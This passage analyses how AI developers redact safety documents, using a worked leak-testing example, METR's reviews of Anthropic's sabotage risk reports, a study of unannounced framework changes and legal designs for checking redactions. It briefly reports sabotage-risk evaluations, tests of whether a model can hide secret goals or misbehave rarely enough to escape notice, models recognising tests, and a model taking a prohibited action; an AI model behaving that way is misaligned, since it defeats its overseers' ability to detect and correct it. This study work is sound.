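Suppose that the developer tests the invented sentence "We review the log of access to the model weights [redacted]." Its draft note reads, "How often we review the log, withheld because an intruder could time a theft to fall between reviews." The true answer is every 30 days. Each group has 200 readers, who answer as follows:

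| Answer | Text alone | Text with note |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 50 | 16 |
| Every week | 64 | 40 |
| Every 30 days (correct) | 60 | 90 |
| Every 90 days | 26 | 54 |

With four options, a reader guessing at random will be right 25 percent of the time. The group with the text alone scored 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so its readers may have been guessing. The group with the note scored 45 percent.

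Two groups would rarely get identical scores even if the note revealed nothing. To allow for this, the developer calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.048

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 9 points, so the note seems to have raised accuracy by between 6 and 24 points. With only 40 readers in each group, the margin would have been 21 points, and the same 15-point difference could easily have been chance. The developer would need about 1,400 readers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point rise from 30 percent.

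The table also shows a leak that the accuracy score understates. The share of readers who thought reviews were at least 30 days apart rose from 43 to 72 percent. That may be enough for a thief to judge whether there is time to escape, even without knowing if the exact interval is 30 days or 90.

A single document can also give a misleading score. A note that led every reader to guess "every 30 days" would look dangerous if that was the true interval and harmless if the true interval was "every day". The developer can check for this by preparing four versions of the document, each with a different true interval, and asking its staff to write a note for each. If they write the same note all four times, average accuracy should be about 25 percent, because readers can't tell the versions apart. A clearly higher average would show that the staff's wording changes with the true interval.

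Language models are cheaper testers than people, but 200 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 200 people, because the margin of error assumes independent answers and the model may repeat the same reasoning each time. The developer should use several models and record refusals separately, since a refusal doesn't show that a model couldn't have found the answer. In the experiment by Lermen and colleagues, the agent refused or declined to name anyone in 22 of 33 cases. The list of options includes the secret, so the developer should use vetted people and models it runs itself.

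### Fixing a leak

The developer in this example could shorten its note to "How often we review the log, withheld to protect our cybersecurity" and test again. If 62 of 200 new readers then chose the right answer, the score would be 31 percent, almost the same as for the text alone. The margin of error would still be 9 points, so the shorter note could be adding as much as 10 points. If the developer tries many wordings and keeps the one with the lowest score, that score will be partly luck, so the developer should test the chosen wording on a new group.

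The developer could also install an alarm, so that the time between reviews would matter less. That would take longer than editing a sentence, but it would make the weights safer.

The developer should not quietly change only the notes that fail the test. Suppose a framework has 20 security redactions with equally specific notes, and four of the redactions hide weak controls. The test flags three of those four, plus one of the 16 that hide sound controls. If the developer makes only the four flagged notes vaguer, a reader who notices the pattern can put the chance of a weak control behind each vague note at 75 percent, up from 20 percent. A database that refuses only dangerous questions has the same problem, because its refusals can reveal what it is protecting.

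Making all 20 notes vaguer would keep the chance at 20 percent, but readers would lose detail that was mostly safe to publish. To justify that under California's clause, the developer would have to argue that mixing specific and vague notes would itself expose the weak controls.

As a compromise, the developer can change every note about the same kind of question, such as how often a check takes place. It then chooses which notes to change without looking at the hidden answers. It should do this before publishing the first edition if it can, because readers can compare a vague new note with a specific old one.

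### What testers may miss

Testers may know less than the people the developer is worried about. A former employee might remember that the developer had no alarm, and a rival that uses the same security supplier might recognize a procedure from a partial description. The developer can recruit outside specialists and give them everything it has published, but not what an intelligence service has stolen.

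A fixed list of questions also limits the test to secrets its designers thought of. Readers of the log example might conclude that the company has no alarm, and a tester who asks only how often it reviews the log would miss this. The tester should ask readers to write down anything they think the document reveals before showing them the list.

A test also cannot anticipate later releases. Suppose the framework passes every check in 2027, and an auditor writes in a 2029 report that log reviews "used to be monthly". Anyone with an archived copy of the framework could then fill in the redacted frequency. The developer should check each new document against its old redactions as well as its current ones. It should also repeat the inference tests when much better models appear, although by then it can only limit the damage, for example by changing the review schedule.

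## Judging a redacted AI safety document from outside

People outside a company can't compare a redacted document with the original, so they have to judge it from the visible text, the reasons given for the redactions, and whatever people who have read the full version are allowed to tell them. For example, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the unredacted text of two of its risk reports and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

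SB 53 does not require these reports in this form. Anthropic now publishes them under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which may meet some legal requirements, while separate documents cover the rest. The state redaction clauses therefore may not apply to the reports. The reports still show what reasons a leading developer gives for hiding text, and what a reviewer who has read that text thinks of those reasons.

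### The pilot report of October 2025

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the original and the redacted version. METR considered four things:

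- what kind of material Anthropic had redacted, and how much;
- whether the public reasons were sound;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency;
- whether any hidden text mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains models and how one generation of models differs from the next, along with the status of some internal research. Its two general reasons were to avoid helping people misuse its models and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the hidden text fell under these reasons and found the redactions "justified on balance". It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which assured readers that the redactions did not affect the text elsewhere.

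Readers learn more from METR's list of subjects than from Anthropic's two reasons. Anthropic checked the review before publication and changed nothing, so it evidently thought the list was safe to publish.

Only the redactions about differences between models affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had used that material to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 for the same conclusions to apply. METR asked for a public summary. The final report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, but not the estimate itself.

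METR's agreement about Opus 4.1 rested partly on redacted information, and METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimate. A reviewer who has read the redacted text can confirm what it says but may be unable to verify it.

The review also found a problem that no redaction had hidden. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Such pressure would make the reasoning less useful as evidence of what the model was doing. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR was not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers to the list, and by the time of publication it had interviewed only one employee to check them.

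### Five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, contains five marked redactions. The introduction explains that the hidden text would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive or proprietary information without enough public benefit to justify it. A footnote at each gap then gives a reason:

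| What the surrounding text is about | Reason in the footnote |
|---|---|
| Whether the model is reliable enough to hide secret goals during tests | Intellectual property protection |
| Automatic filters on training data | Intellectual property protection |
| Sabotage risks at other companies able to train frontier models | Intellectual property protection |
| How similar Opus 4.6 is to Opus 4.5 | Intellectual property protection |
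| A rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights | Public safety considerations |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same four criteria as before. METR accepted the intellectual property label on four redactions, although it noted that one of those passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It would have labelled the fifth redaction "public safety and operational security reasons". METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that some information in one of them could be released with little harm. The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

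These labels would be harder to defend under SB 53. The statute covers trade secrets, while "intellectual property" also includes patents and copyrighted work that anyone can read. Commercial sensitivity alone is not one of the five grounds for redaction. The footnotes also give a reason without describing the character of the missing text, so readers have to guess it from the sentence before the gap. METR had already said publicly that the pilot report's redactions included "technical details" of how Anthropic filters training data. If that description was safe to publish in 2025, a similar one would probably have been safe in the 2026 footnote on the same subject.

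A reviewer's comments can reveal information too. METR did not say which of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. A reader might guess, perhaps wrongly, that it was the one about other companies, since that passage seems the least likely to describe an invention and Anthropic lists "organizations with whom we work" among the details it redacts. Before METR corrected the label, readers had no reason to single out any of the four.

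Anthropic and METR dealt with a similar problem before publication. Under their nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information, and METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. METR disclosed the change, described what it concerned, and said the missing information was not essential to any major conclusion. Readers learned more from that short explanation than from any of Anthropic's five footnotes, and it doesn't appear to have revealed anything sensitive.

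Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, which is a serious weakness because a company with this power can publish favourable reviews and block the others. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants Anthropic to give up the general veto in future and check reviews only for material that needs redacting.

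### Evidence that was missing without a mark

METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out information that it shared only in private messages. Some of that information changed METR's view of particular claims in the Opus 4.6 report.

In one case, Anthropic had tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. The public report stated that the researchers had not drawn out the model's full ability and had no confidence in the results, but it omitted the results themselves. When METR asked, Anthropic said the model had performed poorly. METR withdrew its objection, and Anthropic added information to a revised draft.

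In another case, Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Nothing in the public version showed that either piece of information was missing.

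The omissions mattered more in Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month, which covers all the company's models and several kinds of catastrophic risk. Its table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", withholding the title as well as the text. The entry sits between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. This suggests that the redacted appendix may concern security, but the appendices aren't ordered strictly enough to be sure. The next appendix starts on the same page, so the page numbers don't show how long the redacted one was.

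METR reviewed a different part of that report, on whether AI could automate research and dangerously accelerate it. That section summarized evidence Anthropic had not published, chiefly a survey of 16 employees, but Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions there. According to the report, none of the employees believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

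METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what the survey of Anthropic employees showed. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee's estimate of 45 percent would have counted as evidence of low risk. The survey's title and opening lines stated that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. Five employees at first gave higher answers, as Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere, and the company then contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold.

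METR objected that the summary had counted this missing answer as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. It judged the report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low, but accepted that conclusion because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in an important field.

A reader who checked only for blacked-out text would have found nothing wrong with this section. The summary was short and clear, and the facts that weakened it were in a survey form that few people outside the company had seen.

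### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second general risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised two of the four risk ratings in the 186-page document, though neither went above "low". The post also reports that Anthropic described some weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep the details out of search engines and AI training data. Giving that reason confirms that the weaknesses exist, but this may not tell readers much in a document written to admit risks, as long as the reason doesn't identify any particular weakness.

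Anthropic also had one of its Claude models review the company's assessment of Claude models, and published the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of the review's three criticisms concerned a redaction. Anthropic had entirely withheld an incident that the review rated among the most informative about alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. According to the review, Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

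A model trained by Anthropic is not an independent reviewer, as stated in the review. But the company had little to gain from publishing a complaint about its own secrecy, which makes the complaint more believable. Readers also learned from the complaint that the missing incident was important, which the redaction alone didn't show. They still can't tell whether the incident was alarming or reassuring.

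An abstracted account can leave out the method, the system and the people involved but still show readers what kind of failure occurred and whether anyone caught it. For example, a company could write, "During internal use, a model took an action that its instructions prohibited. Staff noticed within a day, and no one outside the company was affected."

The review also noted omissions. It called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise a risk rating. Only a reviewer with access to the record could have identified these omissions.

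In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought moderately better of the company after reading the document, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Any outside reader has to assume something similar, because a frank report and a selective one can look alike.

Anthropic has since written some of its practice into policy. The brokerage Webull reported that the updated policy requires Anthropic to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports and lets it divide the unredacted review among several outside reviewers. Dividing the review limits how much any one reviewer learns, but a reviewer who sees only part of the redacted text may miss a contradiction with another part.

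### Changes that developers do not announce

Outsiders can measure how often developers change their published frameworks without saying so, by comparing each version with the next and with the developer's account of the revision. *Silent Revision* traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what consequences would follow. The study then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

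Eight of the pairs came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes:

| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment, or its type, had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| That this commitment, or its type, had changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The last two rows together make up the two-thirds of changes that readers could not identify. A stricter critic would count only the 30 percent that developers did not mention at all, since readers of a vague announcement at least know where to look.

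A company's account of its revisions can miss a change. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds originally referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version referred only to "historical rates", with no number or dates, while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI made its commitment to continue enabling outside research and government access discretionary, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this.

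Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers' accounts failed to identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For outright removals, the figure was 74 percent (23 of 31).

The totals leave out some important revisions. xAI made 88 material changes without publishing any account of them, and counting those as unannounced would raise the overall figure from 64 to 71 percent. The study also excluded five revisions that Anthropic published with every edit marked, because the markings show readers every change. The study checked one of these five in full and found that the markings covered all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries missed two.

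The exact percentages are uncertain. The author wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and the only other coders were Claude models. The models' codes nearly always matched the author's on which changes were material, but often differed on whether the developer had announced a change fully or only in part. The finding that developers are less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one is more reliable, because it held in seven of the eight pairs.

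SB 53 doesn't seem to have helped so far. Readers could not identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67 percent of those in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend. But the law requires developers only to justify a material change to a framework, not to list what changed, so they can explain their general aims and leave readers to find the details.

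*Silent Revision* measured removals between editions, not redactions or details that were missing from the start. These removals are close to unmarked omission, because a developer can drop a sensitive commitment from the next edition instead of redacting it.

The findings also suggest caution about omissions that nobody can check. Developers gave incomplete accounts of changes that anyone could find by comparing two public documents, and they have even less reason to be thorough about details that were never public.

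Readers can compare versions only while the old text is available. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which closely follows the wording of SB 53, has an itemised list of changes covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers can't confirm the listed changes. The study also found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number, and two of those replacements were material. Saving a dated copy would help anyone who plans to hold a company to its framework.

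### Whether a stated reason has exposed a secret

There seems to be no public case in which the reason given for a redaction in an AI safety document exposed the hidden text. The nearest example is the criticism that METR reworded before publication, but that criticism described hidden information rather than justifying a redaction.

An absence of reported leaks would be weak evidence that giving reasons for redactions is safe. Anthropic's footnotes are so general that they show little about whether such reasons can reveal what was redacted, and someone who learned a useful secret from a more detailed note would have no reason to announce it.

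### A method for outside readers

An outside reader can learn more by starting with the document's conclusions than by counting its redactions. For example, Anthropic argued in the Opus 4.6 report that the model was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that experience with the older model was partly reassuring about the newer one.

A reader can find the claims that depend on hidden evidence by listing the evidence for each main conclusion and marking anything that is redacted, summarized from an unpublished source, or simply asserted. Anthropic describes the differences between the two models as moderate, and a redaction follows. Readers can compare how the two models behave, because both are public, but they can't judge how much the training changed. In the survey example, the reader would mark the phrase "none of the participants", even though nothing near it is redacted.

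The reader should also look for topics that are missing altogether. A framework can be checked against SB 53's list of ten topics, its own previous edition, and other companies' frameworks.

**A reader can check whether the reason fits the ground.** A competitor might well learn something from a comparison of how two models were trained, so a trade secret claim would be plausible here. If Anthropic had cited public safety, a reader would have been right to ask who could be hurt. When the reason doesn't fit, the company may have labeled the redaction carelessly, as METR thought in the case of the access rule, or it may be hiding the lack of a good reason. The reader can ask the company to explain. A refusal proves nothing, but if the company corrects the label, it has at least looked at the passage again.

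**Readers can judge a redacted document partly by who has seen the full text and what they were free to say.** Anthropic showed the redacted passages to its internal stress-testing team, its technical staff more broadly and some outside reviewers, and asked the outside reviewers to comment on the redactions. This is better than showing them only to lawyers, because a misleading redaction would have many potential witnesses. Readers also need to know whether the company could veto the review, whether the reviewer examined the underlying facts or only read the text, and which parts the review covered, none of which is clear from a statement that "external experts reviewed this report".

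A reviewer's detailed comments are often more useful than its overall verdict. For example, METR found the redactions reasonable but disagreed with the claim about the models' similarity. It thought the models differed too much for the record of Opus 4.5 to offer strong assurance. It based this view on private information about scale and training, and on its own uncertain measurements.

**Remove the hidden evidence and see whether the conclusion survives.** The result, together with what reviewers have said, suggests how far to trust the claim:

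| Without the hidden evidence, the conclusion | Outside reviewers who saw that evidence | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Still holds | Agreed, disagreed or did not exist | Judge the claim on the public evidence, and look into any disagreement |
| Fails | Agreed | Accept it for now, within the limits of what the reviewers checked |
| Fails | Disagreed | Give it little weight |
| Fails | Did not exist | Treat it as the company's assurance |

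A conclusion that fails this test may still be true, because the company may have excellent evidence that would be unsafe to publish. But the reader has no independent reason to believe the conclusion.

Anthropic's overall conclusion about Opus 4.6 could still hold without the claim about similarity, because the report also relies on tests of the model's behaviour, limits to its abilities and monitoring. METR had doubts about some of these too, particularly because models may recognize when they are being tested. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

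Anyone can check that last piece of evidence, but Anthropic expected a substantial share of the sabotage risk to come from its own internal use of the model, where an incident might never become public. For that share, outside readers still depend on what the company and its reviewers choose to tell them.

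## Designing a rule that checks redactions without exposing them

Under California's redaction clause, the public note is the only evidence readers get that a redaction was proper, and a developer that gives more evidence usually reveals more of the protected information. Legislators can ease this conflict by sending the evidence to someone who will keep it secret, or by standardising the public note so that it reveals very little. Each of the six designs below uses one or both methods and has a precedent in another area of law.

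The invented log example from earlier helps to compare them. The developer hides that it reviews the log of access to its model weights every 30 days, and it has no alarm to warn it of a theft between reviews.

### Reasons for the regulator only

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 makes the largest online platforms publish reports on the risks their services create, along with outside audits. Article 42(5) lets a platform remove information from the public versions if it thinks publication might reveal confidential information, seriously weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. The platform must then send the complete reports and its reasons for the removals to the European Commission and the regulator in its home country, but it doesn't have to give the public any reasons.

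Under a rule like this, the developer in the example could tell the regulator exactly how a thief would use the 30-day interval. A competent official would probably accept the redaction and then ask why there is no alarm.

Readers would see no note explaining a redaction, so only the gap and the text around it could reveal what was removed. But Article 42(5) doesn't expressly require platforms to mark what they remove. An AI law that copied it should add that duty, because otherwise developers could remove text without showing that anything is missing.

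The public can't test the reasons, and the design fails if nobody at the regulator reads them. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar weakness. According to the California Legislature's summary, developers would have had to show the Attorney General their unredacted audit reports on request, so the check would have depended on an official deciding to ask.

Random checks can catch improper redactions with little work. Suppose a developer makes 40 redactions, four of them improper. An official who checks ten at random has about a 70 percent chance of picking at least one of the four. With five checks, the chance is 43 percent. The developer can't know which redactions the official will pick, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them.

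### A public version and a confidential version

The US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals at their sites. A company may withhold the specific identity of a chemical as a trade secret, but it must put the chemical's general class in its place. It must also send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the true identity and a written case for secrecy, which has to establish that:

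- the company has kept the identity confidential;
- no other law requires the company to disclose it;
- disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm;
- rivals could not readily discover it by reverse engineering.

The company prepares a full copy of this case for the agency and a "sanitized" copy for the public. Any member of the public can petition the EPA to review the claim. The original act set a $25,000 penalty for a frivolous claim.

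In the log example, the public version could read "how often we review the log, withheld to protect our cybersecurity". The confidential version would explain the missing alarm. An official who had both, unlike an outside reader, could judge whether the public version was as informative as it safely could be.

The public version reveals whatever it describes, and a longer form gives a company more chances to make a mistake. A developer that had to explain publicly why competitors couldn't infer a training method from its model's behaviour might reveal much about the method. An AI law should therefore require a full set of answers only in the confidential version.

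Another chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, sets a standard for the public description. When a company keeps a chemical's identity secret, it must supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as practicable without revealing the features that need protection. For example, a company might call 4-chloro-2-methylphenol a "halogenated alkylphenol" or a "substituted phenol". Both names are true, but a toxicologist would learn more from the first about what to look for.

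This standard is close to California's for redaction notes, except that the EPA reviews the chemical names. Experience with the chemicals law before Congress strengthened it in 2016 suggests that confidentiality claims are common when they aren't routinely reviewed. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95 percent of companies' notices for new chemicals contained some information the companies claimed was confidential. Many of those claims may have been valid, but the EPA had rarely checked.

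### The same wording for everyone

American public companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them. Until April 2019, a company that wanted to hide a price or a formula had to apply to the SEC and give its reasons. Since then, companies have been able to redact a term without applying if it was not material to investors and publishing it would probably cause competitive harm. The SEC later replaced the second condition with a test of whether the company treats the information as private. The company marks each redaction with brackets and prints a standard statement on the first page. SEC staff can later ask for the full contract and the company's reasons.

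A standard statement can't reveal what a particular redaction hides, because it would read the same whatever the company had removed. But the choice to redact still reveals something. In the earlier example of a hypothetical population of developers, standard wording would remove the large leak from the note about repairs, but not the smaller one from the redaction itself.

Research on markets suggests that investors notice redactions. In a 2006 paper, the accounting scholars Robert Verrecchia and Joseph Weber studied contracts redacted under the SEC's older process. They found that companies in more competitive industries were more likely to redact, which fits the idea that many were protecting real secrets. They also linked redaction to the higher trading costs that arise when some investors know more than others. In 2016, Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson reported that almost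 40 percent of companies selling shares to the public for the first time had redacted part of their filings. Those that redacted tended to sell their shares at a larger discount to the price on the first day of trading.

Companies that redact may differ from others in ways that also affect their share prices, so the studies don't prove that redaction caused these costs. But if it did, the discount would discourage companies from redacting without good reason. Readers of an AI framework can't respond by lowering a price, so a developer that redacts too much may lose nothing.

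Standard wording is easy to write and easy to abuse because nobody has to think about whether a particular redaction makes sense. An AI law could guard against abuse by borrowing the SEC's materiality test and allowing a standard note only where readers could assess the risk without the redacted words.

### Categories that every developer withholds

Federal courts in the United States require everyone who files a document to shorten certain details. Under Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, filers generally shorten a Social Security or bank account number to its last four digits, a birth date to the year, and a child's name to initials. Because the rule applies to everyone, readers can't tell from a shortened account number whether a particular person has something to hide.

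An AI law could do the same with a short list of facts, such as the intervals between security checks and the names of security suppliers. Every developer's framework would include the same line for each item, even if the developer had no supplier or a perfect alarm, so the line would reveal nothing about any one developer. Legislators would also be deciding that developers should withhold these facts even when a particular answer is harmless, a question that California's word "necessary" leaves open.

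The list should cover questions where any answer could help an attacker. It should exclude results, such as whether a model passed a safety test, because readers need those most.

This design hides favorable facts as well as unfavorable ones. A developer that checks its logs every hour would want to say so publicly, and if it can do that on its blog, rivals that stay silent will look worse and will again face pressure to disclose. Legislators could forbid such statements, but a ban on true statements by companies about their own safety would invite a First Amendment challenge. It may be better to accept some of this pressure.

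Developers would also lobby for broad categories such as "testing methods", or try to fit their failures into narrow ones. A developer that planned monthly reviews but missed three might argue that the missed reviews were part of its schedule. A good definition would cover "the planned interval between reviews" and exclude any failure to keep to it.

### Auditors who read the full text

Illinois will give auditors the unredacted documents starting in 2028, and California is building up its own supply of auditors. In September 2026, California adopted what the governor's office called the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One of the new laws, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in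 a July 2026 analysis as auditors able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. These organizations could, for example, grade how informative a developer's redaction notes are.

Auditors can't tell the public much if they owe the developer a duty of confidentiality. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405, a companion law, lists exceptions to an auditor's duty, including answering a subpoena, responding to a regulator's official inquiry and taking part in professional peer review. None of these would clearly let an auditor announce that a developer had redacted too much. A law that relies on auditors to check redactions should give them an express right to publish their conclusions.

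An auditor's verdict on a redaction can also reveal what the redaction protects, as METR's comment on one of Anthropic's labels may have done. Legislators could limit auditors to standard wording and totals. An auditor might report, "The developer proposed 20 redactions. We accepted 16. The developer shortened three and withdrew one before publication." Readers would learn that the developer had tried to hide too much, but not in which passages. The totals would reveal more if a document had only one or two redactions, though an auditor could combine the totals for several documents.

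Audits are expensive, and every auditor is another person who could leak or lose the secrets. The most likely abuse is developers hiring auditors who rarely object. In Hattingh's view, private auditors chosen by the developer may lack the interest or expertise to decide disputed trade secret claims, which take evidence and argument to resolve. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory AI audits. If the state assigned the auditor, developers could not choose a lenient one, although they might still try to narrow what the auditor reads.

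### Redactions with an end date

Most secrecy claims made under the Toxic Substances Control Act since 2016 expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The SEC's older confidentiality orders for contracts also had end dates. Ten years would be far too long for most AI secrets, because a training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in three years.

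Expiry works best for facts tied to a date, such as the result of one test. A schedule is harder because it may still be in use when the redaction expires. If the developer in the log example had to publish its 2027 interval in 2030 and still reviewed the log every 30 days, a thief would learn the current schedule. The expiry period could instead begin when the schedule changes, but publishing the old interval would then reveal that the schedule had changed.

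Renewing a redaction also reveals information. If redactions of unrepaired faults expired after six months unless the developer renewed them, attackers would learn from a renewal that the fault was still there. A single fixed term for all security redactions, long enough for almost any repair and with no early release, would be safer, but readers would have to wait for passages that could safely be released sooner.

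A developer could also abuse the design by renewing every redaction automatically, or by destroying the unredacted text before the redaction expires. California's five-year retention period could end before then, so a law with expiry dates must make developers keep the text until after the last expiry date.

### Hattingh's limit on trade secrets

None of these designs helps readers if the hidden text really is a trade secret and they need it to understand the danger. A regulator or auditor who applied California's clause faithfully would have to approve the redaction. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, published shortly before SB 53 became law, Hattingh proposed an exception for such cases. Under this exception, a developer could not redact a trade secret if doing so would keep the public from being reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's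 protocols for managing them. The developer could still redact it on another ground, such as public safety.

Suppose a developer bases its claim of low risk on a new biology test and redacts the whole description of the test as a trade secret. If readers need to know what the test measures to judge the claim, the developer would have to publish that. It could probably still redact a technique that makes the test cheap to run. The exception wouldn't apply to the hidden log interval, because the reason given for that redaction is cybersecurity.

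Hattingh also wanted the state to be able to contest redactions, through a four-step procedure:

1. The developer sends its redactions and its justification for them to the Attorney General.
2. The Attorney General assesses them against the legal standard.
3. If the Attorney General objects to a trade secret claim, the developer can respond and suggest other ways to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes an updated document.

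Legislators could make the review optional or compulsory, choose who has to prove the claim, or assign the review to an independent body. Hattingh considers some form of review necessary to deal with exaggerated claims, but thinks the exception is more important.

The third step is valuable because many disputes over a redaction are about wording. An official who can't think of a safe description may recognise one when the developer offers it. The exchange should stay confidential until it ends, because a public objection to a particular redaction would show rivals and attackers where to look.

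Hattingh argues that the exception would not burden developers much, partly because they would keep considerable freedom over what to put in a framework. But a developer that can't redact the description of its biology test may use that freedom to avoid the exception by leaving the description out. The exception would therefore work only alongside a rule on how much detail a framework needs.

States have limited trade secret protection for safety before. Hattingh cites a California statute that excludes certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania rules on storage tanks that can require disclosure of public health information even if it is a trade secret.

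### How far a state can force disclosure

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the EPA research data on its pesticides, and Congress later allowed the agency to disclose some of it.

The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each batch of data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose its data and submitted it anyway, so it had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. The Court didn't block the law, because Monsanto could seek compensation.

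Other courts have found such expectations without an explicit promise. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Hattingh explains that the court thought Philip Morris could expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

Hattingh therefore urged legislators to include the public-interest exception from the start, before AI developers came to rely on secrecy. California didn't, and since January 2026 its law has expressly allowed developers to redact trade secrets. An amendment that applied only to future documents would resemble the post-1978 rule in *Monsanto*. But a developer whose 2028 document describes a method it invented in 2026 might object that the law still protected the method when it was invented. Legislators could reduce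 that risk by giving long notice or by exempting older secrets for a few years.

States can also argue that disclosure is a condition of selling in their market, which a company can decline by not selling there. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. It refused to treat ordinary selling as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about permits to sell dangerous pesticides. A state would have to persuade a court that selling a frontier AI model is closer to selling a dangerous pesticide than to ordinary selling.

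### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI is using these arguments to challenge AB 2013, California's law on training data. *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that the law requires a high-level summary of the data behind a model and has no exception for trade secrets. One of xAI's two Fifth Amendment claims is that the state is simply appropriating its property. Hattingh knows of no company that has won a trade secrets case on that theory.

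The other claim is that the law restricts xAI's use of its property so severely that it amounts to a taking. To decide this, a court weighs the economic damage, the character and purpose of the government's action, and whether the company reasonably expected secrecy when it invested. Hattingh doubts that a general summary would do xAI much damage, but concedes that a more controlled disclosure, such as to regulators, might serve some of the public interest. By the same reasoning, a confidential justification for redactions is preferable to a longer public one.

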